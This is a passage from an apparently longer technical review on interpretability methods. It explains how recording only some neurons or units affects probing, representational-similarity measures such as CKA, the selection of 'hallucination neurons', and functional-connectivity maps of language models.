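Researchers who study artificial networks often ask simpler questions than which units influence which others. Suppose a researcher records 200 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of an image classifier while it processes photographs. She might conclude that the layer contains information about whether a photograph shows a dog, or that it represents photographs in much the same way as a layer of another network. She might also pick the twelve neurons that respond most strongly to dogs and conclude that the network represents dogs in those twelve.

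Leaving out 1,848 neurons affects each of these conclusions differently. If the 200 neurons reveal information about dogs, the layer contains it, but the layer may also contain information that those neurons don't reveal. The similarity to the other network will usually look too low, by an amount researchers can estimate. The claim about the twelve neurons could be wrong even if the researcher recorded the entire layer, because other neurons may do the same job.

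### Detecting information

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and bases its prediction on the total. A probe on 200 neurons is the same as a probe on all 2,048 in the layer that gives the other 1,848 a weight of zero. The best possible probe on the whole layer is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible probe on any part of it. Common input, which makes unconnected neurons look connected, isn't a problem for probing. If an unrecorded neuron makes the 200 recorded neurons respond to dogs, they still carry information about dogs.

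A failed probe is much weaker evidence. Let $s$ be 1 for photographs of dogs and −1 for all others, in equal numbers, and suppose that two neurons have the activations

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n,$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. A probe on the first neuron is right 54% of the time, and a probe on the second does no better than guessing. A probe on both can subtract one from the other and is always right. Someone who recorded only one of these neurons would conclude that the layer contained little or no information about dogs.

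A probe's success counts as evidence only if researchers test it on examples that played no part in training it or in choosing the neurons, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes achieved high accuracy even on control tasks with random labels. A probe may also detect something other than the intended property. For example, if most of the dogs in the examples are outdoors, a probe meant to detect dogs may detect grass instead, and recording the rest of the layer would not solve that problem.

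### How much of a layer is enough

A random sample of neurons is more likely to contain the information if the network spreads it across many neurons. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons carries the signal $s$ plus its own independent noise, with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging $k$ neurons divides the noise by $\sqrt{k}$, so a probe is right about 58% of the time with one neuron, 74% with ten and 98% with 100. Probing a tenth of the layer is therefore almost as accurate as probing all of it. If only one neuron carried the signal, a random tenth of the layer would exclude that neuron nine times out of ten.

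Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) that image classifiers are often closer to the first case. They picked neurons at random from the last layer before a network's output and trained a linear probe on them for a task the network had not been trained to do. One network, ResNet50, had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs and has 2,048 neurons in that layer. A probe on 20% of them came within 5% of the accuracy of a whole-layer probe on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes.

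Other tasks required far more neurons. The table shows the share of neurons that a probe needed to reach 90% of its accuracy on the whole layer, averaged over random selections.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
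| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

For ResNet50, about 200 neurons were enough to tell breeds of cats and dogs apart, but telling flowers apart took about 1,600. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more neurons. Networks needed fewer neurons if they were trained on a larger set of images, or on images altered slightly to fool them.

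Width seems to make this redundancy possible. When Nanda and colleagues tested versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared, and in a version with only eight neurons, a probe needed about 90% of them. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons, had almost no effect on how many neurons a probe needed, even when the dropout was strong, although it might be expected to make a network spread its information more widely.

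In wide layers, a large enough random sample of neurons captures most of the ways the layer's activity varies. Nanda and colleagues compared probes on $k$ random neurons with probes on the top $k$ principal components, the weighted combinations of neurons that capture the most variance. The probes performed similarly once $k$ exceeded about 20% of the layer. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports a related result without training a new probe.

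This 2025 thesis describes keeping a random group of neurons in a wide final layer, setting the rest to zero, and measuring the network's accuracy. When the group was above a threshold size, the network performed about as well as a complete network whose final layer had only that many neurons.

Nanda and colleagues found that when they dropped neurons, the lost accuracy came mainly from a few classes. A probe on part of a layer could therefore have nearly the same average accuracy as a probe on the whole layer and still fail at one particular class.

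Language models also spread some information widely. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied six open-weight models with one to nine billion parameters. They trained probes to tell 50,000 newspaper and book sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They tested the probes on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the best layer scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 84% of pairs, while the model itself assigned that sentence a higher probability in 78%.

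Wang and colleagues also trained probes on small sets of "neurons", meaning coordinates of the residual stream, drawn from all layers. They chose the sets either at random, repeating this 30 times, or with LASSO, which penalises a probe's weights so that most become zero. The smallest sets contained about ten coordinates, or 0.01% of the total. Even random sets of this size carried some information about grammaticality. The LASSO sets did better, and their advantage grew as the sets became smaller.

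This result is less surprising for coordinates than it would be for neurons. If the model represents grammaticality as a direction in the residual stream, that direction will usually have a component along many coordinates, so each of them carries some information about grammaticality. Layers also pass the residual stream on to later layers, so a random sample can include the same information from several layers. These results don't show whether the model uses that information.

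### Measuring similarity

To compare two layers, a researcher shows both networks the same inputs. Let $X$ be a table of the first layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the second layer. The researcher subtracts each neuron's mean activation from its column. The layers may have different numbers of neurons, and no neuron in one needs a counterpart in the other.

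Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of those in $Y$ that are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds the next most correlated pair that is unrelated to the first, and so on. If the correlations are $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ and the layers have $N_x$ and $N_y$ neurons, the similarity is

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{1}{\min(N_x, N_y)}\sum_i \rho_i^2.$$

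Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relationships between inputs. The matrix $XX^\top$ has an entry for every pair of inputs, which is large if the first layer responds to both in a similar way. CKA measures how well this matrix matches the one for the second layer:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}\big((XX^\top)^2\big)\,\text{tr}\big((YY^\top)^2\big)}}.$$

The trace, tr, here multiplies the corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if the matrices are the same apart from their overall scale, and 0 if the layers' responses are unrelated. Two layers will tend to have a high CKA if each responds similarly to a fox and a cat but differently to a lorry.

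### Why few neurons make layers look different

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, traced the underestimate in CKA to its denominator. If every neuron has a variance of 1 and there are plenty of inputs, each trace in the denominator is proportional to the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of neurons in one layer, including each neuron paired with itself. A neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so these self-pairs make up too large a share of the total in a small sample of neurons.

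The size of the error depends on the layer's dimensionality, $\gamma$, which is roughly the number of independent ways its activity varies. The average squared correlation between two different neurons is $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma$ = 300 and 200 sampled neurons, there are 40,000 pairs. The 200 pairs that match a neuron with itself each have a squared correlation of 1, so they add 200 to the sum of squared correlations. The other 39,800 pairs add 39,800/300, or about 133. The self-pairs are 0.5% of all pairs but contribute 60% of the sum, making it about 2.5 times too large.

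The numerator pairs neurons from one layer with neurons from the other, so it contains no self-pairs and is correct on average. If the samples contain $Q_x$ and $Q_y$ neurons, the expected result is approximately

$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_x-1}{Q_x}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_y-1}{Q_y}\right)}}.$$

Two layers with identical representations and 300 dimensions would thus appear to have a CKA of only 0.40 if a researcher sampled 200 neurons from each. The formula gives these values when the true CKA is 1:

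| Neurons sampled from each layer | 30 dimensions | 300 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Sampling more neurons would change these values, but showing the networks more inputs would not. The absolute number of neurons matters here, whereas the error in effective couplings depended on the fraction recorded. For CKA, 10,000 randomly chosen neurons are usually enough, even if they are a tiny fraction of the whole. If a layer has only 2,048 neurons and the researcher measures all of them, this error does not arise.

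Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out the self-pairs. It also leaves out comparisons of an input with itself, which cause a similar error when there are few inputs. The corrected score still has a small bias because it divides one estimate by the square root of others.

They tested the method on recordings from two monkeys that viewed thousands of photographs. When they split the electrodes in one visual area into two random groups, the true CKA was 1, because both groups sampled the same population. Existing methods gave much lower scores that depended on the number of electrodes. The corrected score was close to 1 even with very few electrodes. Between the two monkeys, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 0.3 in IT, a later area that responds to objects.

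The correction also reversed one of Chun and colleagues' conclusions. They used CKA to test whether a brain area represents object categories differently. For V1, the usual method gave low scores, which suggested that this early area already separated the categories. The corrected scores were near 1, so the apparent separation came from recording with too few electrodes.

### Strong and weak patterns

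Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, explain the underestimate in another way. They break down each layer's responses into patterns across the inputs, ranked by strength. The strongest pattern in an image classifier might separate animals from vehicles, for example, and a weaker one might separate two kinds of bird. If $u_i$ and $w_a$ are the patterns in the two layers, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_a$ are their strengths, then

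$$\text{CKA} = \sum_{i,a} \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}}\,\frac{\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sum_b \mu_b^2}}\,\langle u_i, w_a\rangle^2.$$

The last term is 1 if two patterns are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

With few neurons, the estimated patterns are mixtures of the true ones. The strongest patterns remain recognizable, but weak ones blend together until they barely resemble the originals. Random-matrix theory predicts a threshold that depends on the number of inputs per neuron. Below it, an estimated pattern is almost unrelated to the true one, so two identical layers appear to have different patterns.

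This explanation is compatible with the one based on self-pairs. Sampling also changes the estimated strengths of the patterns, and Kang and colleagues point out that the two changes offset each other in CKA's numerator. The denominator contains only the strengths, so nothing offsets the error there.

Kang and colleagues also built a method to estimate the true similarity. They assume that the strengths of the patterns follow a power law, calculate how much mixing a given number of neurons would cause, and then try to correct for it. In simulations where the true similarity was 1, the estimate was near 1 with about 20 neurons. The method can recover only the few strongest patterns, but these have the greatest effect on CKA. Its accuracy also depends on how well a power law describes the real population.

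Recording too few neurons can even make the model that is less similar to the brain score higher. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models, one that matched the brain's three strongest patterns and one that matched the next three. The second model was more similar to the brain overall, as measured by a version of CCA that uses only the top ten patterns. When they sampled 30 neurons, the first model scored higher because the patterns it shared with the brain were easier to detect. Chun and colleagues' formula suggests that CKA is less prone to this error, because if both models are fully recorded, comparing them with the same sample of the brain shrinks their scores by the same factor on average.

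Because CKA gives most weight to strong patterns, a high score does not mean that two sets of neurons carry the same information. Nanda and colleagues found that in a ResNet50 trained on images altered to fool it, a random 10% of a layer's neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the full layer. The score was similar across image sets, but probe accuracy varied widely between tasks. Telling two flowers apart may depend on a pattern too weak to affect CKA.

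### Few inputs and other measures

Using too few inputs can make unrelated layers look alike. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, in its survey of earlier work, notes that CKA can report spurious similarity depending on the ratio of neurons to inputs. For two layers with entirely random, independent activity, Chun and colleagues give the uncorrected score as

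$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{P}{Q_x}\right)\left(1+\frac{P}{Q_y}\right)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of inputs.

 

For two layers of 4,096 neurons, this is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000. That 2026 survey's warning therefore matters for language models, whose layers are wide. Leaving out the comparisons of each input with itself removes this error, but sampling neurons still causes an underestimate unless a researcher corrects for that too.

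Some measures are easier to estimate than CKA. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related measure, the centered kernel distance (CKD), which adds up the squared differences between the two layers' matrices instead of dividing by their sizes. An unbiased estimator exists for its square. With $M$ inputs and samples of $N_x$ and $N_y$ neurons, the variance of that estimator is at most a constant times

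$$\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N_x} + \frac{1}{N_y}.$$

With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each layer, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. Increasing the inputs to a million reduces it only to 0.02, because the number of neurons then limits the precision. The error falls at the same rate however complex the inputs are, so natural photographs need not require vastly more data than simple shapes. A drawback is that, without CKA's division, the distance changes if one layer's activations are larger. Xiong and colleagues also assume that researchers sample the neurons at random, which they acknowledge is not always possible in a brain.

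Random sampling does not bias a simpler quantity, the squared distance between a layer's responses to two inputs, apart from an overall scale, because this distance is an average of squared differences over single neurons. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, compare estimating it to estimating the average height of Chileans by measuring 500 of them. In their simulations, distances based on 50 neurons correlated well with the true ones. CKA needs a correction because its denominator depends on pairs of neurons.

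All of these results rely on random sampling. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that if a researcher is more likely to sample some types of neuron than others, CKA converges to the score for a differently weighted population, so adding more neurons does not remove the bias. Giving more weight to underrepresented neurons can correct the score if the researcher knows each neuron's chance of selection, but no weighting can recover a type of neuron that the sample never includes.

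### Choosing the best-scoring units

Researchers who want to find neurons that encode a property score every neuron and keep the highest-scoring ones, so their subset is not a random sample. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, none of which carries any information about dogs, and a researcher correlates each one with the labels of 100 photographs. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the highest of the 10,000 will be nearly 0.4. That neuron's correlation will average zero on new photographs. Researchers can detect this error by testing on new data or using many more photographs.

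A second problem, which more data does not solve, is that several neurons may carry the same information. Suppose that two neurons have nearly identical activity and that a good probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. LASSO uses an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum is 1 whether the probe puts all the weight on one neuron or half on each, so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron it selects. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for a single neuron but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for an even split, so the probe shares the weight between them. A researcher who used LASSO could therefore report one neuron as the location of the information and miss the other.

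Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a handful of neurons may be enough to localise grammaticality, since probes on about ten selected coordinates worked well. But probes on ten random coordinates also picked up some of the signal. The selected coordinates are more informative than most, though they may not be the only place where the model represents grammaticality.

Cavus and colleagues tested for this problem directly. Gao and colleagues had earlier identified "hallucination neurons", a very small set whose activity predicts whether a language model's answer is false. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in two versions of Google's Gemma 3 4B, one specialised for medicine. Each version has 348,160 neurons in its MLP layers.

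The researchers generated ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from each of three collections, and kept only the questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output and trained a probe with an L1 penalty to tell the two groups apart. They took the neurons with nonzero weights as candidates.

The probes detected wrong answers better than chance in all six combinations of model and question collection. As with the scores for the worm's wiring, a detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check whether the general-purpose Gemma's candidate neurons were a unique set, Cavus and colleagues then looked for other neurons with similar activity, repeated the search on resampled data and compared the candidates with the highest-ranked neurons from a probe with an L2 penalty.

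| Questions | Neurons selected | Detection score | Selected neurons with a close correlate | Overlap between resamples | Selected neurons also ranked highly under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 10 | 0.82 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 0.97 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 0.63 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. Selection was only moderately stable across resamples, even when the questions came from the same collection. The overlap between two resamples is the number of neurons selected in both divided by the number selected in either, so two sets of ten with six in common would score 0.43.

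A correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share about half their variance, so a closely correlated neuron may not be a perfect substitute. Probes trained on one set of questions and tested on another provide stronger evidence that substitutes exist. The neurons selected for NQ-Open and BioASQ did not overlap, yet the NQ-Open probe scored 0.81 on BioASQ questions. Different small sets of neurons can evidently detect many of the same wrong answers. No neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's sets, although one recurred across two collections and both models.

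Interventions had small effects. When Cavus and colleagues set the nine neurons from their main TriviaQA search to zero, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so selecting the neurons added only about one percentage point to the drop. If the selected neurons promoted false answers, one might have expected accuracy to rise. The drop could also be explained by a more general impairment of the model, which Cavus and colleagues did not check for.

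### Small groups that do matter

Some behaviours do depend on a few neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. For each of ten million prompts, they multiplied every MLP neuron's activation by how fast the log-probability of the model's most likely next token changes with that activation. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked those that appeared together unusually often, and divided the linked neurons into groups.

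One group of six neurons, spread over six layers containing 86,016 neurons, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel sound after "an". Shilov and colleagues removed the six on 8,000 new prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The median divergence was 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little.

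They also did the reverse, keeping the six neurons and removing all the others in those layers except four that are important for a large share of all prompts. The median divergence was just 0.053. This test supports a claim about location much better than a probe does. If other neurons in those layers could have taken over, removing the six would have done less damage.

The six neurons are partly redundant. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would probably have concluded that none of them mattered. A random sample would not have found the group either, because a random 20% of the 86,016 neurons would contain about one of the six on average, with a 26% chance of containing none. By contrast, 20% of ResNet50's neurons was enough for a good probe on CIFAR10.

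Groups like this account for only part of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of these groups, including ones for addition, closing brackets and copying names from earlier in the text. Using groups of at most 128 neurons, they could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons, or on small groups that the search missed.

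### Which conclusions a subset supports

A probe that succeeds on a fair test supports the claim that the layer contains the information, whether the researcher chose the neurons at random or for their high scores. How much a failure counts against that claim depends on how many neurons carry the information. If $m$ neurons each carry it and the researcher samples a fraction $f$ of the layer at random, the chance of missing all of them is about $(1-f)^m$. For a 10% sample, that chance is 90% if one neuron carries the information, 35% if ten do and 0.5% if fifty do. A failed probe on a random sample is therefore reasonable evidence that the information is not widespread, but little evidence against its being held by a few neurons or available only from a particular combination of them.

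A random sample can also support a claim about similarity if the researcher corrects for the number of neurons and inputs. Sampling only the highest-scoring neurons would not support that claim, because they are not representative of the layer.

To show that a property is located in particular neurons, a researcher has to show that removing those neurons disrupts the behaviour and that the remaining neurons cannot make up for the loss. This requires evidence about the neurons outside the set.

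## Do functional-connectivity maps of language models inherit the bias?

Several research groups have mapped functional connectivity in language models with methods borrowed from brain imaging. They record a model's activity as it processes text, correlate its units with one another and analyse the resulting network. Most of these maps use plain correlations, so leaving out some units would not change the correlations among the rest. But many of the links join units that have no connection, even when the researchers record every unit in a layer. Missing units matter more for measures of the whole network, such as its hubs and communities.

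### Predicting performance from correlations

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced graph probing. The researchers gave a language model a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and recorded the residual stream at one layer. Each coordinate of the residual stream has one value per token, much as a neuron in a brain recording has one measurement per time step. The link between two coordinates is the correlation between their values across the text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 768 coordinates per layer, which makes 294,528 pairs.

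They then trained a probe to use these correlations to predict the model's perplexity on the same text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. For each model, they used roughly 10,000 texts and kept a fifth for testing. The table shows how much of the variation in perplexity linear probes explained ($R^2$).

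| Model | Probe on activations | Probe on correlations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.86 |

The correlations contain information about how well the model performs. Part of their advantage may come from their number, since a layer has hundreds of times as many pairs of coordinates as single coordinates. A probe can also succeed even if none of the coordinates influence one another.

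When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of links, $R^2$ was still above 0.6. But they had to record all the units to find those links, so the result does not show that recording 1% of the units would be enough. In GPT-2, 1% of the units is eight coordinates, which have only 28 links between them, or about 0.01% of the total. A random 10% of the units would have about 1% of the links, but these would be a random selection, not the strongest.

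Some coordinates are hubs, with strong links to many others. In two Qwen2.5 models, Zheng and colleagues averaged the maps over all the texts and picked the top 50 hubs. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in every text.

To find out whether hubs matter, Zheng and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Removing random coordinates reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the most active ones reduced it by at least 20%. Removing hubs reduced it by between 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. They do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. Either way, the largest model scored at most about 30% without its hubs, and guessing would score 25%.

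The hub coordinates are evidently important. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the models use the pattern of links itself, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion. Setting a coordinate to zero removes all the information it carries, so the damage may have nothing to do with its correlations.

The map also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 3 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the new coordinates each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. With suitably adjusted weights, the model would behave exactly as before, but the map would gain a link. The same hubs recur from text to text, however, which suggests that trained models treat some of their actual coordinates differently from others.

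### Links without connections

Coordinates in the same layer do not send signals to one another. Each is a sum of contributions from that layer and earlier ones. A correlation between two of them must therefore come from a shared source, as it does for the two neurons driven by $h$. That source is either in the network's earlier computations or in the text. For example, two coordinates may be correlated because both respond to French text.

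In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) applied graph probing to models that process images as well as text. They describe their map as a view of correlations "rather than a literal wiring diagram of the model". They also drew separate maps from the image tokens and the text tokens. The hubs in these maps recurred less consistently from one example to the next than those in the combined map. The separate maps came from the same units in the same run of the model, so whether a unit is a hub depends partly on the data.

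Text also provides fewer independent samples than it has tokens, because activations stay correlated across tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that these correlations arise largely because some features of the text persist. Removing persistent features from the activations weakened the correlations considerably, while removing a feature that did not persist had no such effect.

If two unrelated coordinates each have a correlation of $\rho$ between one token and the next, which fades geometrically with distance, $T$ tokens are worth only about

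$$T\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}$$

independent measurements of the correlation between them. With $\rho$ = 0.9, a text of 1,024 tokens is worth about 107, and the typical chance correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.10. Longer texts would reduce this noise, but they would not remove links that come from shared input.

### A connectome of attention heads

Attention heads in different layers can be connected, so researchers can compare a map of the correlations between heads to the model's weights. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transformer Connectomics*, drawing a structural map from the weights and a functional map from the activity.

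If head A is in an earlier layer than head B, its output can affect B's queries (what B looks for), its keys (which tokens match) or its values (what B copies from them). Li and colleagues add up the strengths of these three pathways:

$$\text{SC}(A \to B) = \|W^A_{OV}W^B_{QK}\| + \|W^A_{OV}(W^B_{QK})^\top\| + \|W^A_{OV}W^B_{OV}\|.$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ converts what a head reads into what it writes, and $W_{QK}$ determines which tokens it attends to. The vertical bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is large if A writes in directions that B reads. It doesn't have to be inferred from activity, but it measures how strongly A could influence B, not how strongly it does on a given text.

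For the functional map, they measured a head's activity at each token as the length of the vector it added to the residual stream. They then correlated these lengths across tens of thousands of tokens of varied text.

All the heads in a layer read from the same residual stream, and Li and colleagues regard this shared input as the main source of misleading correlations. To correct for it, they measured the length of the residual-stream vector at each token and removed the part of each head's activity that this length could predict. The correction uses only one number per token, while the vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so two heads that respond to the same feature can remain correlated.

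For example, suppose the residual stream carries two independent signals, $u$ and $v$, each with variance 1, and that its length is $u + v$. Two unconnected heads both respond to $u$, with independent noise of variance 1, so their correlation is 0.5. Regressing out $u + v$ reduces the shared signal from $u$ to $(u-v)/2$, which has variance 0.5, so the correlation falls only to $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$.

The correction can also create a link. If one head responds to $u$ and the other to $v$, they are uncorrelated before the correction. Afterwards, the first retains $(u-v)/2$ and the second $(v-u)/2$, so their correlation is −0.33. Brain-imaging researchers get a similar artefact when they subtract the average signal of the whole brain. Li and colleagues set negative correlations to zero before looking for communities, partly for this reason.

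Llama-3.1-8B provides a useful check because each layer's 32 heads are in groups of four that share key and value weights. After the correction, the average strength of the correlation between two heads in the same layer was 0.360 if they belonged to the same group and 0.176 if they did not. The map therefore reflects a real feature of the design, but it shows that feature as a link between heads that cannot send each other signals.

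Li and colleagues then compared the two maps for pairs of heads in different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between structural and functional strength was 0.075 overall. It was 0.173 in the first third of the layers, 0.104 in the middle third and 0.011 in the last third. Even in the early layers, structural strength therefore accounts for only about 3% of the variation in functional strength.

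The correlation varied across layers differently in two smaller models with the same number of layers and heads. In GPT-2 Small, it was 0.20 in both the middle and late layers. In Pythia-160M, it was 0.40 in the early layers and −0.07 in the late ones. The correlation across the whole network was close to zero in both models.

Missing units could explain some of this mismatch. Both maps omit the MLP layers, which Li and colleagues consider as important as attention. One head can influence another through MLP neurons, as Ana influenced Ben through Carla, and a single MLP layer can drive two later heads at once. Either would correlate the heads' activity without adding to the structural strength between them.

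The weak match could have several other explanations. The model may rarely use a strong pathway on ordinary text. Structural strength is never negative, but a head that suppresses another can produce a negative correlation. The functional map also leaves out the direction of each head's output, which determines which later heads can read it. We cannot tell from the weak match alone how much each of these matters.

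### Recovering part of a known circuit

A functional map may still group heads by what they do. Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads to seven roles in the circuit for identifying an indirect object. Without using these roles, Li and colleagues divided their functional map into communities, which are groups of heads linked more strongly to one another than to the rest of the network.

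They scored the match between communities and roles with normalised mutual information. The score is 0 if a head's community gives no information about its role and 1 if the two groupings are identical.

| Map | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained model, before correcting for shared input | 0.41 |
| Trained model, after correcting for shared input | 0.37 |
| Trained model, with the roles shuffled among the 26 heads | about 0.17 |
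| Same design with random weights | 0.05 |

The stricter baseline is 0.17, because some agreement arises by chance when 26 heads have seven possible roles. Both scores for the trained model were significantly higher, so the map recovers part of the circuit.

Some of the agreement may reflect the heads' positions. Heads with the same role in this circuit often sit in the same or neighbouring layers, and heads in the same layer share their input. Shuffling roles only among heads in nearby layers would help separate the effect of role from that of position. Li and colleagues propose using the map to find candidate circuits, which researchers would then test by intervening.

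### Mapping the shared sources

If shared sources create the correlations, another approach is to estimate the sources. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which brain-imaging researchers use to separate a recording into overlapping networks. It treats each unit's activity as a weighted sum of a few independent sources:

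$$x_i(t) = \sum_k A_{ik}\,s_k(t).$$

Here $s_k$ is the activity of source $k$ and $A_{ik}$ is its weight for unit $i$. Units with large weights for the same source form a functional network. If this model is correct, hiding some units does not change the weights of the others, as long as enough units remain to tell the sources apart. ICA should therefore be less affected by missing units than methods that try to infer direct connections.

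Liu and colleagues applied ICA to the outputs of GPT-2's MLP layers, a total of 9,216 units. They had trained the model to sort news articles by topic, which it did with 86.1% accuracy. Setting a random 15% of the units to zero lowered accuracy only to 84.9%. Setting the units in ten functional networks to zero lowered it to 55.6%, although these made up less than 2% of the total. Setting just one network of 36 units to zero lowered it to 57.5%.

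The method did not find stable networks in every model. Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from a large batch of text and looked for similar ones in individual samples. Across four kinds of text, they counted 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models spread their functions across more networks than ten components can capture. Another possible explanation is that some of the networks ICA finds in a larger model depend heavily on the particular text.

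### How missing units change a network

A partial correlation measures how closely two units are related after accounting for all the other recorded units, so leaving out a unit can change it. In an example from *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020), the partial correlation between two variables is zero, but it would be 1/3 if the third variable that links them were not recorded.

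Leaving out some units can change even a map of plain correlations if researchers keep only the strongest links. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such maps from attention heads, keeping a fixed share of all pairs. Leaving out some heads would alter the cutoff, so a link could appear or disappear even though its correlation stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues measured how far each map resembled a "small world", a network with tightly linked neighbourhoods and short paths between them. Their index is

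$$\text{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}}\cdot\frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}.$$

$C$ is the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of the same unit are also linked to each other. $E$ is the inverse of the shortest path length between two units, averaged over pairs of units. The denominators are the values for randomly rewired networks in which each unit keeps its original number of links. The index was higher in models that did better on a reasoning benchmark, and it generally rose as one model improved during training. The maps contain only attention heads, so the paths cannot pass through MLP neurons.

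Omitting one important unit can make paths much longer. Suppose ten units form a ring, and an eleventh in the centre is linked to all of them. The average distance between two units on the ring is 1.8 steps. Leaving out the central unit raises this average to 2.8.

Clustering is more robust to a random loss of units. If a researcher keeps a random fraction $f$ of the units, a triangle and a chain of three units each survive with a probability of about $f^3$, because all three units must be kept. The share of chains that close into triangles therefore stays roughly the same. If the researcher instead keeps a random fraction $f$ of the links, a chain survives with probability $f^2$ but a triangle with probability $f^3$, so clustering falls to $f$ times its original value. *Statistical properties of sampled networks* also found, in real networks, that sampling units changed clustering only a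 little, while sampling links reduced it sharply. Zheng and colleagues' test with 1% of links differs from both cases because they kept the strongest links rather than a random selection.

Random sampling also reduces every unit's number of links by roughly the same factor, so the largest hubs usually remain hubs. But leaving out a whole type of unit can change the ranking. Suppose one head has strong links to 40 MLP neurons and five other heads, while a second has strong links to ten heads and no MLP neurons. The first has more than four times as many links in total, but a map of heads alone would make the second look like the bigger hub.

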